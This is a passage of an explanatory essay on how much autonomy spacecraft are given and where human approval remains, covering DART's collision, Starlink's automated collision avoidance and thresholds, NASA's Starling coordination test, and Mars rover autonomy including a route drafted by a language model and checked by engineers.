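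DART launched on April 15 and performed well for eight hours, although people on the ground noticed irregularities in its navigation. As it began its final approach, they saw that it was using far more propellant than expected. They realised the mission would probably end early, but they could not intervene.

The trouble began with a GPS receiver whose velocity measurements were off by about 0.6 metres a second. DART's software continually estimated its position and speed and compared the estimates with its measurements. When the two differed too much, the software discarded its estimates and started again from the receiver's data, including the wrong velocity. The estimates then drifted away from the measurements again, causing another reset about every three minutes throughout the mission. Each time, the thrusters fired to correct errors that were mainly in the software's calculations.

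A setting called the gain should have stopped this cycle. In simplified form, navigation software of this kind works as follows:

*new estimate = old estimate + gain × (measurement − old estimate)*

A high gain makes the software follow its measurements closely, while a low gain makes it rely more on its own estimate. As an invented example, suppose a wrong velocity adds 0.6 metres of error every second and the software corrects its position once a second. The error levels off at about 6 metres with a gain of 0.1 and at about 60 metres with a gain of 0.01. DART had the same weakness. Its team had lowered the gain shortly before launch and hadn't tested the change properly. Investigators found that the original, higher gain would have stopped the cycle.

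The team's earlier tests couldn't have revealed the fault either, because they simulated a GPS receiver that measured velocity perfectly. Most of the team didn't know that the software used the velocity reading at all. The design was also supposed to tolerate an error of up to 2 metres a second, but it couldn't handle the real error, which was less than a third of that.

DART was meant to switch to a laser-based sensor near MUBLCOM to measure the distance between the two craft. The software would make the full switch only if DART flew through an imaginary sphere with a radius of 6.3 metres, located 200 metres behind the satellite. DART missed the sphere by less than 2 metres. As a result, it steered straight at the satellite using direction readings that grew more accurate, but it had no distance readings from the sensor.

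DART's collision avoidance system activated 1 minute and 23 seconds before impact, but it used the same faulty navigation data as the rest of the craft. At the moment of collision, DART was closing on the satellite at 1.5 metres a second, while its software calculated that it was 130 metres away and moving away. Just under four minutes later, DART began its planned departure because it had calculated that its propellant was nearly gone, though about 30% remained.

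Both craft survived, and MUBLCOM returned to service after the impact triggered an automatic reset. DART, which had cost $110 million, met none of its 14 requirements for close-range operations.

A command link would probably have given the ground a chance to prevent the collision, since people noticed the navigation problem hours earlier and could have ordered DART to stay away until they understood it. A last-second rescue would have been much less likely. NASA didn't know at the time that the two craft had collided, so people watching the same misleading data might well have approved the next step. A hold point protects a mission only if the people approving the next step have data that the craft's error hasn't corrupted.

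The root causes the investigators listed included poor software development, inadequate testing, schedule pressure, inexperience and weak supervision of the contractor, but not DART's missing command link. For future craft, they recommended a collision avoidance sensor completely independent of the main navigation sensors. This would have helped DART with or without a person in the loop.

### Human approval in satellite servicing

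Two years after DART, the US defence research agency DARPA took a more gradual approach with Orbital Express, a pair of satellites that practised docking and refuelling. In early tests, the servicing craft paused at set points until controllers gave it "authority to proceed". They removed these pauses in later tests as their confidence grew. In May 2007, a sensor computer on the servicing craft failed while the two satellites were apart. The craft backed away automatically, and people on the ground spent about a week working out how to bring it back and dock again. DART could not have done either, because its avoidance system relied on bad data and nobody could send it a new plan.

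Commercial servicing has kept people involved in the riskiest steps. In April 2021 Northrop Grumman's Mission Extension Vehicle-2 docked with Intelsat 10-02, a communications satellite that was still serving customers, to take over its steering and extend its life. The servicing craft used its cameras and other sensors to fly the approach, but it held its position at planned distances while controllers checked the data and authorised the next move. This method works well in geostationary orbit, where controllers have constant contact with almost no delay and the approach can last for hours. The operators had good reason to use that time, because a collision could have ruined another company's working satellite.

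A spacecraft still needs a working escape manoeuvre even when controllers on the ground have approved its approach. In November 2024 ADRAS-J, an inspection craft built by the Japanese company Astroscale, came within 15 metres of a discarded rocket stage that could neither help with the approach nor keep itself steady. Before ADRAS-J reached its target point, its onboard system detected a problem with its attitude relative to the stage and moved it away safely. Controllers had planned the approach and could try again another day, but the spacecraft had to start the retreat itself.

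## Avoiding collisions between satellites

Satellite operators usually learn of a possible collision hours or days ahead, so a person could approve almost any single avoidance manoeuvre in time. In a large constellation, the number of manoeuvres makes individual approval difficult. Satellites in Starlink, SpaceX's internet constellation, planned and carried out more than 200,000 manoeuvres themselves in the six months to the end of May 2026. Other operators still work through many warnings by hand.

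Collision avoidance follows roughly the same steps each time. Sensors track the objects, and a screening service compares their predicted paths and warns of close approaches. Staff or software then calculate the probability of a collision, compare it with a threshold, plan a manoeuvre and coordinate with the other operator, if there is one. Finally, the spacecraft fires its thrusters.

### Aeolus and Starlink 44

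In late August 2019, US Air Force tracking data suggested that Aeolus, a European satellite that measured winds, might collide with Starlink 44 at 11:02 UTC on Monday, September 2. Experts in ESA's Space Debris Office calculated the probability of a collision and watched it rise over several days. On Wednesday, August 28, they contacted SpaceX, which replied within a day that it had no plan to act (ESA, 2019).

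On Thursday evening the probability of a collision passed 1 in 10,000, ESA's threshold for a manoeuvre. Engineers prepared a manoeuvre that would raise Aeolus by 350 metres but kept monitoring. They made the final decision on Sunday, when the probability had reached about 1 in 1,000, and sent the commands. Aeolus fired its thrusters three times on Monday morning, half an orbit before the predicted approach, and contacted the ground about half an hour after the approach.

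In a statement quoted by Business Insider, SpaceX said that when the two teams last exchanged emails, on August 28, the probability of a collision was only about 1 in 50,000 and both judged a manoeuvre unnecessary. The probability later rose to about 1 in 600, but SpaceX said a bug in its on-call paging system kept the Starlink operator from seeing the messages about the increase. ESA could still move its satellite safely because it knew from the earlier exchange that Starlink 44 would stay on its path. Holger Krag, ESA's head of space safety, said nobody was at fault but called negotiation by email "archaic".

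### How a Starlink satellite avoids a collision

Starlink satellites do most of their collision avoidance on board. *Conjunction Assessment and Deconfliction Paradigm for Co-located Satellite Constellations*, by Hejduk, Miller and other engineers from NASA, SpaceX and a software supplier, describes how the system worked in 2023. Every eight hours, a US Space Force squadron compared each satellite's planned path with its catalogue of tracked objects. It reported every object that would enter a large volume around the satellite, including those that posed no danger on the current path. The satellite could therefore check a change to its path against these reports without waiting for another screening.

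About every ten minutes, the satellite recalculated its position and looked 48 hours ahead. If it was going to drift out of its assigned place in the constellation, it planned a correction. It also checked its path for dangerous conjunctions and changed the plan until the risk was acceptable. Twelve hours before a planned manoeuvre, the software locked the plan, after which only the collision avoidance program could change it. The satellite sent the details to the ground at the next reasonable opportunity.

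| Step | ESA with Aeolus in 2019 | Starlink |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking and warning | The US military supplies data and analysts study them | Software passes warnings to the satellites |
| Collision probability | Analysts calculate it and follow its changes | The satellite calculates it |
| Threshold | People set it and decide when to act on it | People set it and the satellite applies it |
| Manoeuvre plan | Engineers prepare it | The satellite prepares it |
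| Coordination | Staff exchange emails | People agree rules beforehand and handle exceptions |
| Execution | Staff send commands for the burn | The satellite starts the burn itself |

### Collision probability

Nobody knows exactly where two satellites will be when they meet. Tracking gives a best estimate of each position and a covariance, which describes how large the error may be in each direction. Analysts combine the two uncertainties into one cloud of possible positions for one object relative to the other. They also combine the two objects into one circle, whose radius is the sum of their radii. The collision probability is the share of the cloud that lies inside the circle:

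*collision probability = probability density of the relative position, integrated over the circle*

The objects usually pass so fast that their paths are almost straight during the encounter, so analysts can do this calculation on a flat plane at right angles to the relative motion. If the uncertainty is the same in every direction on that plane and much larger than the objects, the integral is approximately

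*P = (R² ÷ 2σ²) × e^(−d² ÷ 2σ²)*

Here R is the combined radius, σ the uncertainty (one standard deviation) and d the predicted miss distance. If R is 10 metres and σ is 200 metres, the probability of a collision is only 1 in 800 even when the prediction is a direct hit, because the satellites will probably be a few hundred metres from their predicted positions. The probability falls to 1 in 10,000 at a predicted miss of about 450 metres and to 1 in a million at about 755 metres.

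A low probability can also result from poor data. If σ is 1,000 metres instead of 200, a predicted direct hit has a probability of 1 in 20,000. An operator with a threshold of 1 in 10,000 would ignore it, although better tracking might show that the objects were about to collide. An analyst who notices the large uncertainty can ask for more observations, and software can do the same if someone has written a rule for it.

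### What a lower threshold buys

The threshold sets how much risk an operator accepts without acting. In an invented fleet of 10,000 satellites, each satellite passes within a kilometre of another object ten times a year. The combined radius is 10 metres and the uncertainty is 200 metres, as before. If the predicted passes are spread evenly over the plane and each manoeuvre removes all the risk from its conjunction, the formula gives these results.

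| Threshold | Satellite moves if the predicted miss is below | Manoeuvres a year | Expected collisions a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No manoeuvres | – | 0 | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 450 m | 20,000 | 0.8 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 755 m | 57,000 | 0.008 |
| 3 in 10,000,000 | 817 m | 67,000 | 0.0024 |

Lowering the manoeuvre threshold from a 1 in 10,000 chance of collision to 1 in a million cuts the accepted risk to a hundredth of its previous level but less than triples the number of manoeuvres. Preventing one collision this way takes about 47,000 extra manoeuvres. Lowering the threshold again, to 3 in 10 million, takes about 1.7 million extra manoeuvres for each further collision prevented.

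When tracking is poor, a low threshold leads to more manoeuvres. With a tracking uncertainty of 1,000 metres, the fleet would never move at the 1 in 10,000 threshold, but at 1 in a million it would move for every predicted miss of less than 2.8 kilometres. Operators can therefore avoid many manoeuvres by improving their tracking data, without accepting more risk.

In its report to the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), SpaceX (2026) gives its collision-probability threshold as 3 in 10 million, compared with an "industry standard" of 1 in 10,000. It also applies criteria based on miss distance. SpaceX has more reason than most operators to be cautious, because a risk that a company with one satellite might reasonably accept adds up over thousands of satellites, and debris from a collision would threaten the rest of its fleet and everyone else in nearby orbits.

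### Approving every manoeuvre

SpaceX reports its manoeuvres every six months. Advanced Television's *Starlink explains real risks of orbital collision* (2025) gives the two earlier totals below, and *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* gives the third. The last total adds two figures from SpaceX's 2026 report, 65,137 manoeuvres for first-generation satellites and 142,015 for second-generation ones.

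| Period | Avoidance manoeuvres |
|---|---|
| June to November 2024 | 50,666 |
| December 2024 to May 2025 | 144,404 |
| June to November 2025 | 148,696 |
| December 2025 to May 2026 | 207,152 |

These totals alone don't isolate the effect of a lower threshold, because they also depend on fleet size, the amount of other traffic and tracking quality. In the latest period, first-generation satellites averaged about 36 manoeuvres a year each and second-generation satellites about 46.

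The latest period lasted 182 days, so the fleet made about 47 manoeuvres an hour, or one every 76 seconds. The number of staff needed to approve them all would depend on how long each approval took. The following estimates assume that it takes five employees to keep one post filled day and night.

| Staff time for each manoeuvre | People on duty at once | Employees needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 2 | 10 |
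| 10 minutes | 8 | 40 |
| 1 hour | 47 | About 240 |
| 20 hours | About 950 | About 4,700 |

SpaceX could easily afford ten people to approve manoeuvres, but they would add little safety. In two minutes, a person can do little more than look at the probability the satellite has already calculated, and would probably agree almost every time. Reviewing every manoeuvre as carefully as ESA did for Aeolus, with several experts following the case for days, would take thousands of staff. The actual staffing numbers would be higher, because warnings don't arrive evenly and people would also have to examine conjunctions that turned out not to need a manoeuvre.

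Human approval would also have done little to prevent the failures SpaceX reports. In 22 cases during the period, a satellite did not reduce the risk as intended. In 19 of them, the predictions for the other object were late, inconsistent or too inaccurate. The other three happened when an outage of Space-Track.org, the US military's data-sharing website, delayed the warnings. A human operator would have had the same late or faulty data. However, the figures come from SpaceX itself and cover only failures to reduce a known risk, not unnecessary manoeuvres.

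### When both satellites can move

Debris stays on a predictable path while a satellite dodges it, but another satellite may dodge too. If two satellites are due to cross at the same height, one can avoid the collision by climbing 350 metres, but if both climb 350 metres, they are on a collision course again.

Hejduk and colleagues compare this danger to the 2009 collision between the satellites Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251. The comparison is loose, because Cosmos 2251 was defunct and couldn't manoeuvre, but the collision shows how much debris such a mistake could produce.

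The simplest remedy is for one side to stay on its path. Under an agreement between NASA and SpaceX, Starlink satellites make all the avoidance manoeuvres. NASA announces its own planned manoeuvres at least 24 hours ahead and doesn't change them afterwards, so that there is time to include them in the normal screening. This works, but SpaceX has to do all the avoiding, and NASA loses some freedom to react quickly.

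SpaceX uses a different arrangement when another operator's satellite is climbing or descending through its fleet. The other operator is responsible for moving its satellite early on, and SpaceX takes over closer to the approach. This leaves SpaceX time to act if the other operator's maneuver fails or only partly works. SpaceX says that outside such agreements, other satellites moved for Starlink fewer than 20 times in the six months.

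Neither arrangement is enough when two self-steering fleets share an orbit and both plan maneuvers only hours ahead. Even if the operators have agreed that one fleet will make all the avoidance maneuvers, a satellite in the other may make a routine correction at the same time. Screening every eight hours may not reveal either satellite's plan to the other until it is too late.

### The Starling test

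NASA faced this problem when it prepared Starling, four CubeSats that can plan their own manoeuvres. It had intended to fly them at 555 kilometres, among the Starlink satellites, but its collision analysts advised going 10 kilometres higher, according to SpaceNews. The two fleets would still pass close enough for NASA and SpaceX to practise coordinating them after Starling finished its main mission.

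In the design that Hejduk and colleagues describe, both operators send their satellites' predicted paths, including planned manoeuvres, to a hub on the ground. The hub checks each new path against all the others and should return any warnings in less than a minute. Operators can submit a path as an idea to test, as one they will adopt if it proves safe, or as the one they intend to follow regardless.

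If a conjunction is too risky for either operator, the hub lists it on a shared board. Either operator can then claim responsibility for moving or refuse it, for example because a thruster has failed. Once one operator claims responsibility, the other should avoid changing course until the satellites have passed. If one refuses, the other knows it must act.

The team first considered a hub that would reject any new path that created a dangerous conjunction. They found that this would put the burden on whichever operator updated its path last, penalising those that updated often. They also considered letting the hub assign responsibility, but it would need confidential details about every fleet, and operators from different countries would have to accept its orders. The team chose voluntary claims, which regulators could audit afterwards.

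A nine-month trial, planned to start in January 2024, would test the automated system on conjunctions far below the usual risk threshold. People would be on the loop for these, watching the system and able to stop it with a "kill switch". Staff would handle any dangerous conjunctions by hand, keeping people in the loop for those cases.

SpaceX later built the screening service that the trial used. In March 2025, NASA reported that Starling had accepted responsibility through this service, then planned and carried out a manoeuvre autonomously, "resolving a close approach with a Starlink satellite". On a page revised in March 2026, NASA calls the event a "conjunction simulation test", which suggests the satellites were never in real danger of colliding. Hunter (2025), in *NASA Small Spacecraft & Distributed Systems*, lists the trial as complete but gives only its goals.

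The test shows that a satellite can go from accepting responsibility to firing its thrusters without a person planning the manoeuvre. None of these accounts gives the number of conjunctions, the response times or the failures, so they can't show how reliable the system is. In the case NASA describes, only Starling had to move. A harder test would have satellites from both fleets change their plans at the same time, or cut off one operator's link just after that operator had claimed responsibility.

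### What people still decide

At SpaceX, people no longer decide on most individual manoeuvres, but they choose the threshold and therefore how much risk the fleet may impose on others. They also negotiate who moves for whom. These agreements need regular attention, because a company may start launching satellites through a neighbour's fleet or change its propulsion system. (Evading a hostile craft is a different problem, since its operator won't agree to any such rules.)

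Staff also deal with exceptions. Some operators publish no contact details, and SpaceX says that in high-risk cases it looks for another way to reach them and moves its own satellite if that fails. Among new satellites, those that have just reached orbit are the most likely to cause surprises. After launch screening ends, it can take one to several days, and sometimes weeks, for the military to begin regular checks on them. Five of SpaceX's 22 failures involved satellites in this gap.

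Crewed stations need more care because a mistake could kill people, and a manoeuvre can disrupt a docking or a spacewalk. NASA has long used two collision probability thresholds for the International Space Station. Controllers move the station if the probability is above 1 in 100,000, unless this would seriously disrupt the mission. If it is above 1 in 10,000, they move the station unless the manoeuvre would put the crew at greater risk. A computer can calculate the probability, but people have to judge whether an exception applies. SpaceX exchanges trajectory data with NASA so that Starlink satellites can pass safely through the station's altitude.

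China had no comparable understanding with SpaceX in 2021. It complained to the United Nations that its space station had twice had to avoid Starlink satellites that year (Barrett, 2022, *Fortune*). SpaceX had claimed "zero risk" of a Starlink satellite hitting a large spacecraft, because its satellites can manoeuvre. That ability helps a station's controllers only if they know what the satellite will do, and a satellite can lose the ability to manoeuvre. Barrett notes that a solar storm had just brought down 40 of 49 newly launched SpaceX satellites.

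### Full automation or human coordination

SpaceX's main argument against human approval is that some warnings leave too little time for it. SpaceX's *Stargaze*, which describes a tracking system that uses the fleet's nearly 30,000 star trackers, gives an example from late 2025. A Starlink satellite was due to pass about 9,000 metres from another company's satellite. Five hours before the approach, the other satellite made an unannounced manoeuvre that reduced the distance to about 60 metres. The Starlink satellite planned an avoidance manoeuvre within an hour of the system detecting the change.

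SpaceX says the response might have failed if a person had had to approve it. But about four hours remained, which was enough time for a ten-minute approval if the satellite was in contact with the ground. The example is better evidence for rapid tracking and screening than for removing human approval, because a service that checks every eight hours could have missed the danger.

Faster automation could also prevent some unnecessary manoeuvres. Planning and coordinating a manoeuvre by hand can take several days, so operators sometimes commit to it before they know whether they need it. Nathan Benz, who managed the Starling test, says his team occasionally made a manoeuvre that it could have avoided by waiting. If satellites can respond within hours, their operators can wait for better data before deciding.

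Supporters of human coordination can answer that a simple rule won't always pick the best satellite to move. A satellite may be low on propellant or about to photograph a flood, and its operator may not want to share this with a competitor's computer. The Starling design partly meets this objection, because operators can keep their reasons private and change their own rules for claiming or refusing a conjunction. People can still make special arrangements by telephone.

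A more serious weakness of automated coordination is that it needs both sides to take part. SpaceX says many operators don't share predicted paths, or share bad ones, and that Chinese and Russian operators often provide neither paths nor contact details. Its satellites can avoid such craft by moving early and often, but this doesn't work if both fleets do it without telling each other. In that case, human contact between the operators, perhaps through their governments, may be the only way to agree who should move.

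Shared rules still have not kept up with satellite traffic. In 2023, Hejduk and colleagues found that operators did not have to register contact details with a screening service, and had no common risk threshold or standard way for their computers to exchange decisions. SpaceX's 2026 report describes many of the same gaps. International liability law can help settle who pays after a collision, but it does not give either satellite the right of way.

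The US Department of Commerce is building a civilian traffic service, TraCSS, and planned to use the results of the Starling test. In April 2025, the journalist Peter B. de Selding reported that the department expected full operations by January 2026. SpaceX's report shows that the military's screening and website were still important to its fleet in the first half of 2026. SpaceX now offers its own screening service free to operators that share their predicted paths, which could make fast coordination common before governments agree on any rules. Competitors would then rely on a company whose satellites are involved in many of the conjunctions.

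Regulators could, as the Starling team proposed, check afterwards whether each operator had moved its satellite when it should have. They would need comparable records from every fleet, but SpaceX complains that few other operators have to publish theirs.

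## Science observations and rover driving

Mission teams readily let a spacecraft choose what to observe, because a poor choice usually loses only some data or time, while waiting for approval can mean missing the event. A dust devil on Mars may vanish before a command could arrive from Earth. NASA's Spirit and Opportunity rovers therefore analysed their own images to detect dust devils, according to *Adaptive sampling with PIXL on the Mars Perseverance rover* (2024). When the software was wrong, the only consequence was an image with no dust devil in it.

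The case for delegation is weaker when an observation could damage the craft. Turning towards a target can point a camera at the Sun or turn the solar panels away from it, and driving to a rock can leave a rover stuck. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes how Perseverance's operators weighed one such risk. In July 2025, scientists wanted the rover to grind a flat patch on a small rock that would probably move under the drill. The operators debated whether the movement could damage the rover, concluded that it could only interrupt the work, and went ahead. The rock slid and the drill stopped, but it had already ground deep enough for the instruments.

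A choice can also be irreversible without damaging anything. Perseverance can't reuse a sample tube after sealing it. In spring 2025, with eight tubes left, the scientists asked for a way to empty a tube in case they found a better rock, and engineers developed one for unsealed tubes. Deleting data is also irreversible. In *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft*, Castano, Vaquero and colleagues imagine a mission to Neptune whose software would search its readings for a rare magnetic event and discard them if it found none, so scientists would never learn of an event the software missed.

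### Remote Agent and Earth Observing-1

In May 1999, NASA let an AI program called Remote Agent control the probe Deep Space 1, almost 100 million kilometres from Earth. Operators sent it goals instead of a timed list of commands. One part of the program made a plan, another carried it out, and a third compared the probe's behaviour with a model to find and repair faults.

On May 18, about a day into the test, Remote Agent failed to switch off the ion engine on schedule. Two of its processes were each waiting for the other, so neither could continue. Operators saw from the telemetry that the engine was still running, stopped the experiment and returned the probe to its usual software. Within hours they traced the problem to a rare timing error that ground tests had never triggered. They decided not to send a correction because they judged that new code was a greater risk than the small chance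 of the error happening again.

In a shorter test on May 21, the team simulated three faults. Remote Agent restarted an electronics unit, ignored a sensor that gave false readings, and switched to a steering mode that didn't use a stuck thruster. People had been able to rescue the experiment when the program froze because an ion engine pushes so gently that a few extra hours of thrust did no serious harm. If the program had frozen during a landing, they would have had no time to step in.

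NASA's Earth Observing-1 satellite used similar methods for routine science. From 2003, its onboard software searched images for volcanic eruptions, floods and changes in ice. When the software found one, it rearranged the satellite's schedule to take another image on a later pass, provided the new plan stayed within limits such as power and memory. The experiment worked well enough to become the normal way of running the satellite until the mission ended in 2017.

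### Choosing rocks with AEGIS

AEGIS is software that picks rocks for a rover's instruments. It grew out of a rock detector that chose targets for extra pictures during Opportunity's long drives. On Curiosity it aims ChemCam, an instrument that fires a laser at a rock up to about seven metres away and works out the composition from the light of the vaporised material. After a drive, it works like this:

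1. A camera photographs the ground around the rover.
2. The software looks for closed outlines that could be rocks or patches of bedrock.
3. It removes candidates that fall outside limits set by people, such as those too small or too far away.
4. It ranks the rest by properties such as brightness, size and shape, according to what the scientists asked for.
5. ChemCam measures the best candidate, and the rover sends the result to Earth.

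Without AEGIS, the rover would have to wait for scientists to see its new surroundings, or fire its laser in a direction they had chosen blindly. Raymond Francis and colleagues reported in 2017 that, over 2.5 kilometres of driving, AEGIS picked the material scientists most wanted more than 93% of the time, compared with an expected rate of about 24% without it. This doesn't show that AEGIS chooses better than a geologist would from the same picture, but no geologist could see the picture in time. Scientists can still examine the area the next day and choose a different rock.

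Scientists can also choose the target themselves and use AEGIS only to refine the aim. For example, if they pick a mineral vein so thin that a small pointing error would make ChemCam's laser miss, the software finds the vein in a close-up image and corrects the aim before the laser fires.

### Dynamic Targeting

A satellite in low Earth orbit has even less time to choose a target, because it passes over the ground at about 7.5 kilometres a second. In July 2025, JPL began testing Dynamic Targeting on CogniSAT-6, a small commercial satellite. The first application was avoiding clouds, which spoil many pictures of the Earth's surface. Each test followed these steps:

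1. The satellite tilts 40 to 50 degrees forward and photographs the ground that it will pass over in 60 to 90 seconds.
2. It copies three of the camera's 32 colour bands to an onboard AI processor. Copying all of them would take too long.
3. While the satellite turns back to look down, a neural network marks the clouds in the picture.
4. The software finds the strip with the least cloud. It has six seconds for the whole analysis.
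5. The satellite tilts sideways by the angle for that strip and takes the final picture.

Before each test, engineers on the ground calculate the possible sideways angles. They have to allow for the Earth's rotation, which at the equator moves the surface by up to 42 kilometres in 90 seconds. Because the software selects only from these angles, people can check beforehand that none would endanger the satellite.

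JPL's *How NASA Is Testing AI to Make Earth-Observing Satellites Smarter* reports that a satellite looked ahead along its orbit, analyzed the images onboard and chose where to point its instrument in less than 90 seconds, "without any human involvement". No one could have approved the final picture, because a satellite in low orbit is usually out of contact with the ground. But people had already decided where to run the test, what to look for and how far the satellite could turn.

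JPL had completed eight flight tests by August 29, 2025. The tests revealed practical problems, such as colour bands that didn't line up when the camera pointed so far ahead. Engineers dealt with this partly by training a single-band classifier. The tests show that a satellite can photograph the area ahead, use the image to determine where to point, and turn in time, but eight tests are too few to show how many cloudy pictures the method would prevent over a year. Japan's GOSAT-2 satellite already routinely steers one of its instruments away from clouds.

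The next applications would look for storms, eruptions and wildfires. If the software missed an eruption, scientists would miss out on a picture that they probably wouldn't have had without the software either. The risk would be greater if emergency services came to rely on the satellite and took the lack of an alert to mean that there was no fire.

### Driving with AutoNav

Driving errors can end a mission. In 2009 Spirit became stuck in sand and never got out. Even so, Perseverance chooses most of its own path with AutoNav, because it would cover very little ground if people had to approve every few metres.

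Drivers on Earth send the rover a destination and mark "keepout zones" that it must not enter. *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* (2020) and *MLNav* (2022) explain what the software then does:

1. It uses pairs of images to build a height map of the ground ahead.
2. It generates a branching set of possible paths and sorts them by how well they lead towards the destination.
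3. Starting at the top of the list, it checks whether the rover could follow each path without hitting anything.
4. It stops checking at a cut-off and takes the best safe path found so far.
5. The rover drives a short way and the process repeats.

The safety check uses nearly all of the computing time, so the software doesn't check every path. It may therefore miss a shorter route further down the list, but this only makes the drive take longer.

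Perseverance had driven 42.3 kilometres by December 11, 2025. Maimone and colleagues divide the distance by driving mode.

| Mode | Who chooses the path | What happens at an obstacle | Share of distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid all | The rover | It steers around | 75.3% |
| Guarded | People | It stops | 0.6% |
| Unguarded | People | It follows the path regardless | 23.4% |

They also write that over 90% of the driving was autonomous. That figure probably includes drives on which the rover analysed the terrain but still followed a path sent from Earth. The 75% figure is more informative about human oversight because it counts only the distance over which software chose the path.

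On June 19, 2025, Perseverance drove a record 411.7 metres in a day, 403 of them in AutoNav's "avoid all" mode. It has averaged 93 metres an hour in this mode, compared with 82 in the unguarded mode. Human planners may take over on the hardest ground, so the difference doesn't prove that AutoNav is faster than they are.

People also set the limits on what AutoNav may attempt. The original tilt limit was 16 degrees, based on how a test rover performed in pure sand. This was enough for nearly all driving in the first three years, but for two months in spring 2024 the rover couldn't use AutoNav at all because the ground was too steep or rocky. Engineers ran simulations to see which limits they could safely relax, and also changed the software.

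The new software went into use in August 2025, before the engineers had finished testing it. Their full-scale test rover couldn't drive normally because several of its motors had gone to another experiment. They switched off the untested new driving features and planned to enable them later. Testing was also slow because the team was short of staff. Between September 2024 and December 2025, 25 people left the group that operates the rover's wheels, arm and drill, and because of budget cuts, the group could replace only 40% of them.

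### When the rover has to stop

AutoNav measures the shape of the ground, but as *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) points out, shape alone doesn't reveal how much the wheels will slip. In autumn 2024, Perseverance started up a slope that its drivers had expected to be easy. The soil gave so little grip that onboard limits ended many drives early, before the rover got stuck, even though the team had raised the limit on slip. The drivers had to find another way up. They noticed rocks poking through on the northern side, guessed that the ground was firmer there, and got the rover across to it, sometimes by driving backwards.

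A few weeks later, the rover had trouble measuring its own movement, which it normally does by comparing successive pictures of the ground. The method had worked 99.83% of the time, but on one featureless stretch of 75 metres it failed 34 times, and the rover stopped early on two days. For the next drive, the team switched off the usual protection and required only one successful measurement every 20 metres. This exception was reasonable because the ground there was firm and the rover can free itself even if its wheels turn through 20 metres without moving it forward.

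Longer drives also make the rover less certain of its position. According to Universe Today's *NASA's Techno-Wizardry Grants The Perseverance Rover Greater Autonomy*, its longest autonomous drive covered 699.9 metres over three days, and this uncertainty kept it from going further. JPL has since given the rover a program that compares its pictures with a stored map made from orbit. The program runs on a fast processor with some faulty memory, so the rover accepts a position only if two runs agree, normally to within 10 centimetres. On February 2, 2026, the first run failed, but the next two matched and the rover updated its position without help from Earth.

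### A route drafted by a language model

Claude, a generative AI model made by Anthropic, drafted Perseverance's routes for December 8 and 10, 2025. Rover drivers normally plan the routes by placing waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, where the rover starts following new instructions.

According to Anthropic, JPL engineers first gave the model data and lessons from years of driving the rover. The model used the orbital data to join ten-metre segments into a route, then criticised its draft and revised the waypoints. It also wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

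The engineers ran these commands on the rover's digital twin, which checked more than 500,000 variables. The engineers also had ground-level pictures that the model hadn't been given. These showed the sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor more clearly, so the drivers divided the route more precisely there. Anthropic describes the changes as minor. Perseverance drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second.

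JPL says the AI created the route "without the input of human route planners". This is true only of the draft, since people prepared the model's information and corrected its plan. According to Anthropic, which sells the model, JPL's engineers estimate that the method will halve planning time. To test that estimate, they would need many more drives and would have to count the time spent preparing data and checking routes. It would also help to know how often drivers correct their colleagues' routes.

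AutoNav still steered around obstacles between the waypoints, and NASA's map of the second drive shows the planned and actual routes as separate lines. The two systems need different kinds of oversight.

| | Language model | AutoNav |
|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | On Earth | On the rover |
| Main information | Images and slopes from orbit | The rover's own view of the ground ahead |
| Result | A draft route for the whole drive | The next stretch of path |
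| When people can check the result | Before the rover moves | Only afterwards |
| What catches a mistake | Engineers and a simulation, then AutoNav | Limits and checks on the rover |

Engineers can plan rover routes with a language model whose output they can't predict, as long as they check each route before sending it to the rover. They can't check AutoNav's choices before the rover acts on them, so they have to test AutoNav well enough to trust it on ground nobody has seen up close. A language model would need the same level of testing if it ran on the rover and its routes were followed without review.

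Human checking has its own weaknesses. Drivers may look less closely after a long run of good drafts, and a simulation can't include a hazard that nobody has noticed. The sand ripples were easier to judge because people could compare the model's route with a second set of pictures.

### From commands to goals

Perseverance also decides when to do much of its work. The ground team used to set the times of activities in advance, but since October 5, 2023, software called the Onboard Planner has adjusted the schedule to suit conditions on Mars and the time each activity actually takes (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026, *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*). People still choose the activities, but the rover can change its plan to fit them in. This is close to the goal-directed operation that ECSS calls E4.

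*Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026) reports that by December 2025 the planner had run for more than 700 Martian days and carried out over 12,000 activities. It revised the schedule 16 times a day on average. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet boosted rover's productivity* (2026) reports that the planner raised scientific productivity by more than 10%. One reason to expect a gain is that operators can allow less spare time for activities that might overrun.

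JPL introduced the planner in stages and decided never to turn on some of its features. Operators also needed to anticipate what the planner would do. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (2020) describes a plan to run the same core scheduling method on Earth, so people could see how the rover might respond to a set of activities and later reconstruct what it had done.

Two JPL studies examine how this work would change for a spacecraft with much more autonomy, such as the imagined Neptune mission. Scientists would first list their goals, and could ask for more observations than the spacecraft had time or power to make. They would then agree on priorities, which the software would use to decide what to drop. A quick simulation would show whether the goals were feasible, and more detailed ones would show what might happen if, for example, the camera reset or an observation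 ran late. The team would adjust the goals until the likely outcomes were acceptable, and only then send them to the spacecraft.

Afterwards, operators would have to work out why the spacecraft did what it did. When a spacecraft follows a fixed list of commands, they can predict its condition and look for differences from the prediction. *Operating Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft* (Castano, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) explains that this doesn't work with an onboard planner, because a small difference in the spacecraft's condition can lead to a completely different but equally correct plan. Operators would instead compare what happened with the range of simulated outcomes, and need records of the readings behind each decision.

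The Neptune study tried mock-ups of such tools with JPL operators and scientists and found the tools suitable. These results are preliminary, and nobody has yet used the full set of tools to run a real mission of this kind.

Castano and colleagues warn that good planning software can also make a failing part harder to notice. If a battery slowly lost capacity, the planner could drop the least important observation each day and still meet its main goals, so its reports would look normal. Operators would discover the problem only by examining the battery readings, perhaps after the spacecraft had lost the reserve it needed to survive a fault.

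## Military space functions

Military satellites do much of the same work as civilian ones, but an opponent may try to deceive them, cut their communications links or destroy them. An opponent who works out the rules a satellite's software follows can trigger them on purpose. Mistakes can also do far more harm than a wasted photograph, since an attack on the wrong satellite could start a war.

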